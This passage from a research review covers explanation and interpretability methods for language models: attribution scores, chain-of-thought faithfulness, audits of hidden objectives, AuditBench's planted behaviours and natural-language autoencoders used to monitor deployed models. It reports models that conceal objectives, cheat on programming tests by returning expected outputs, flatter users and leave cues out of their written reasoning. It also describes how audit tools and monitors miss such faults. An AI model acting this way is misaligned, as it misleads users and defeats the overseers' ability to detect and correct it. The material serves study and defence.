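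If "ignore capital letters" had a score near zero, the developer could not tell whether the model had overlooked the requirement or had met it without needing the instruction, as Vitale and colleagues point out. The developer would have to read or test the code to find out. Another weakness is that FeatureSHAP measures the similarity of code by comparing wording, syntax and data flow, which Vitale and colleagues concede may not capture whether two programs behave alike. For example, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" hardly changes a program's text but can easily break it.

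To test FeatureSHAP's scores, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, so the sentence should have scored close to zero. Across four models and two tasks, its average score was between 0.010 and 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. In a harder test, they inserted text from another programming task and compared FeatureSHAP with a language model that guessed the scores after reading the prompt and the output. FeatureSHAP's average score for the inserted text was lower in five of eight comparisons and higher in three, though its median was always zero.

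The test is easier to pass than it looks, because removing the sentence from the full prompt had no effect in any retained case, and this removal is one of the comparisons that the Shapley value averages. The test also cannot show whether the parts that did influence the output received the right scores.

### A survey of 37 people

Vitale and colleagues then showed six explanations, three for each task, to 37 people from their academic network. They describe the participants as practitioners, but about 70% were doctoral or master's students and only seven worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one of the code-writing examples had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

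The faithfulness question asked participants whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the output. They could answer only by comparing the highlights with what they themselves would consider important, so the question measured plausibility.

The usefulness ratings are also weak evidence about debugging, because participants did not have to find a fault. They said whether the highlights would help them accept, change or reject an output, but the researchers did not check whether participants' choices were right, and the study had no comparison group without highlights. One participant would have rewritten the prompt after seeing that the model gave little weight to part of it. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others.

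### Reasons that the model writes itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text and can leave out factors that determined the answer, so the chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Models were given multiple-choice questions with cues towards particular answers. In one version, the question followed worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). In another, the user said that a certain answer seemed right. The models tended to follow both cues. Accuracy fell most, by about 36 percentage points, when GPT-3.5 saw a suggested answer and no worked examples. In their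 written reasoning, the models argued for the wrong answer and hardly ever mentioned the cue.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic repeated the idea with newer models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it:

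faithfulness score = answers where the reasoning mentions the hint / answers that the hint changed

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, while DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did so 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

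The questions were multiple-choice, and a model can use a hint without any reasoning. On a problem that it can solve only by working through several steps, it may have to write down more of its reasoning. However, newer models need to write down less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

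A model's written reasons are more useful for debugging when they contain something suspicious. If a model writes that it chose an answer because a professor favoured it, the practitioner can test for that specific fault by removing the professor's remark from the prompt. If the reasoning never mentions the professor, the practitioner learns very little about whether the remark affected the answer and should still run the test.

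Readers do not seem to discount written reasons in this way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with how often the answers were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

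### SHAP scores turned into prose

Language models can also describe the output of other explanation tools in plain language. This might help, since few of the practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' survey could say what the axes of a SHAP chart meant. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such descriptions help with decisions, but they used language models rather than people as judges in all of their experiments.

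The model being explained was a set of boosted trees that predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, turned the SHAP scores for 60 weeks into short texts of a type rated highly for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then served as the judges, making 2,730 judgments in total. They always had the prediction and the input features. The table compares their accuracy with and without the text when all other information was the same.

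| Task for the language-model judge | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the prediction's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Say how the prediction moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a prediction from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
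| Recognise a prediction from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements was significant. The first two rows show the same comparison on the same 60 weeks, but accuracy was lower with the text in one and higher in the other, so differences of this size are probably noise. The judges were also poor at the task. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the language models were in any condition of these two experiments. Texts might still help a judge who can do the task.

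The last row shows the only significant effect on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs by making earlier consumption implausibly low in winter and implausibly high in summer. The language models' texts described the resulting SHAP scores faithfully but made the strange inputs sound normal, and the judges then noticed half as many of the bad predictions. The texts also slightly reduced false alarms on normal weeks, so they seem to have made the judges more willing to call any prediction reliable.

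In the second experiment, the real texts raised the judges' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale, and placebo texts written about a different week raised it to 3.90. The two kinds of text did not differ significantly, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content. However, the rise with the placebos narrowly missed significance, and the real texts did not significantly raise confidence in the first experiment.

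Results from language models may not carry over to people. A language model can read a list of SHAP scores without help, so a paraphrase adds little, but a person who cannot read the scores might learn from one. Fluent writing might also reassure people more easily, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect. The result for corrupted inputs is a good reason to test these paraphrases on bad data before showing them to users, and to display a separate warning when the inputs are unusual.

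### Four teams and a hidden objective

Attribution and written reasons both describe a model from the outside. Other tools analyze its activations, the numbers passed between the network's layers as it runs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such tools help people find a fault they do not know about. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective when asked.

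Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams provoked the model into odd behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of features that people can try to label. For example, a feature might be active whenever the text concerns computer code. The labels can be misleading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, researchers found that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

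The game shows that people with enough access can find a hidden fault, which is more than most of the experiments with heat maps achieved. It does not show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the teams that had them also had the training data. An outside auditor who can only send messages has the same access as the team that failed. The game also had only four teams and one model, too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

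### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers have started to replace them with language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public parameters. One copy flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

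They made four versions of each, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The simpler training against admitting it used replies that kept the behaviour secret, and the stronger training also penalised replies that revealed it.

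The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Reads or changes activations | Successful runs |
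|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the investigator began, with automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three without automatic prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

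The three best tools only changed how the investigator prompted the model. They did better than ordinary chat only when another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all.

Five tools used the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 points better.

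### Why a working tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues had first checked whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, and then measured whether the investigator succeeded with it. Tools that did well on the first test often failed the second. They traced this to three problems:

- **Too little use.** In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automatic prompts, the investigator never tried it.
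- **False leads.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued them. Investigators who read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone.
- **The wrong hypothesis.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

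The last case resembles the spike at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' study, where the evidence was visible but many data scientists did not follow it up.

The investigator sometimes succeeded much more often with tools that read activations. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in eight, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14. However, it reached 15 with two of the tools with automatic prompts, which had no access to the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so the results may be better than on an unfamiliar model.

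None of the tools that read activations helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the investigator found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the simpler training against confession.

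A small language model is a convenient investigator, but an engineer or a stronger model may have different difficulties. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as investigators improve. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training on a narrow task leaves clear traces in a model's activations.

One later method uses these traces directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared single neurons in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

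### Translating activations into text

Lists of features are hard to read, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter them heavily before an investigator could use them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to describe activations in sentences instead. One turns an activation h into a text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone:

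h → text → ĥ

Training adjusts both models to make ĥ as close as possible to h. Leaving important information out of the text makes the reconstruction worse, so the first model learns to include it. But the training doesn't explicitly reward the text for being true or even readable. In principle, a sentence could help the second model reconstruct the activation and still mislead a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training, for example by naming a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the texts indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written this in its replies. Reading the model's written reasoning could not have revealed this belief, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave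 differently in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

They also gave the method to language-model investigators, who had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These investigators outperformed those with other tools and could succeed without the training data, which all the successful teams in the 2025 game had. This result is more encouraging than AuditBench's, but it comes from an investigation of one model, and AuditBench showed how much a tool's success can depend on how researchers trained the model.

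Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey stated in December 2026 that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, which has proved difficult. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

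Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic monitors deployed models with systems based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. They can still flag a suspicious case when the model's written reasoning looks harmless, but someone then has to confirm the suspicion in another way, for example by changing the prompt and rerunning the model.
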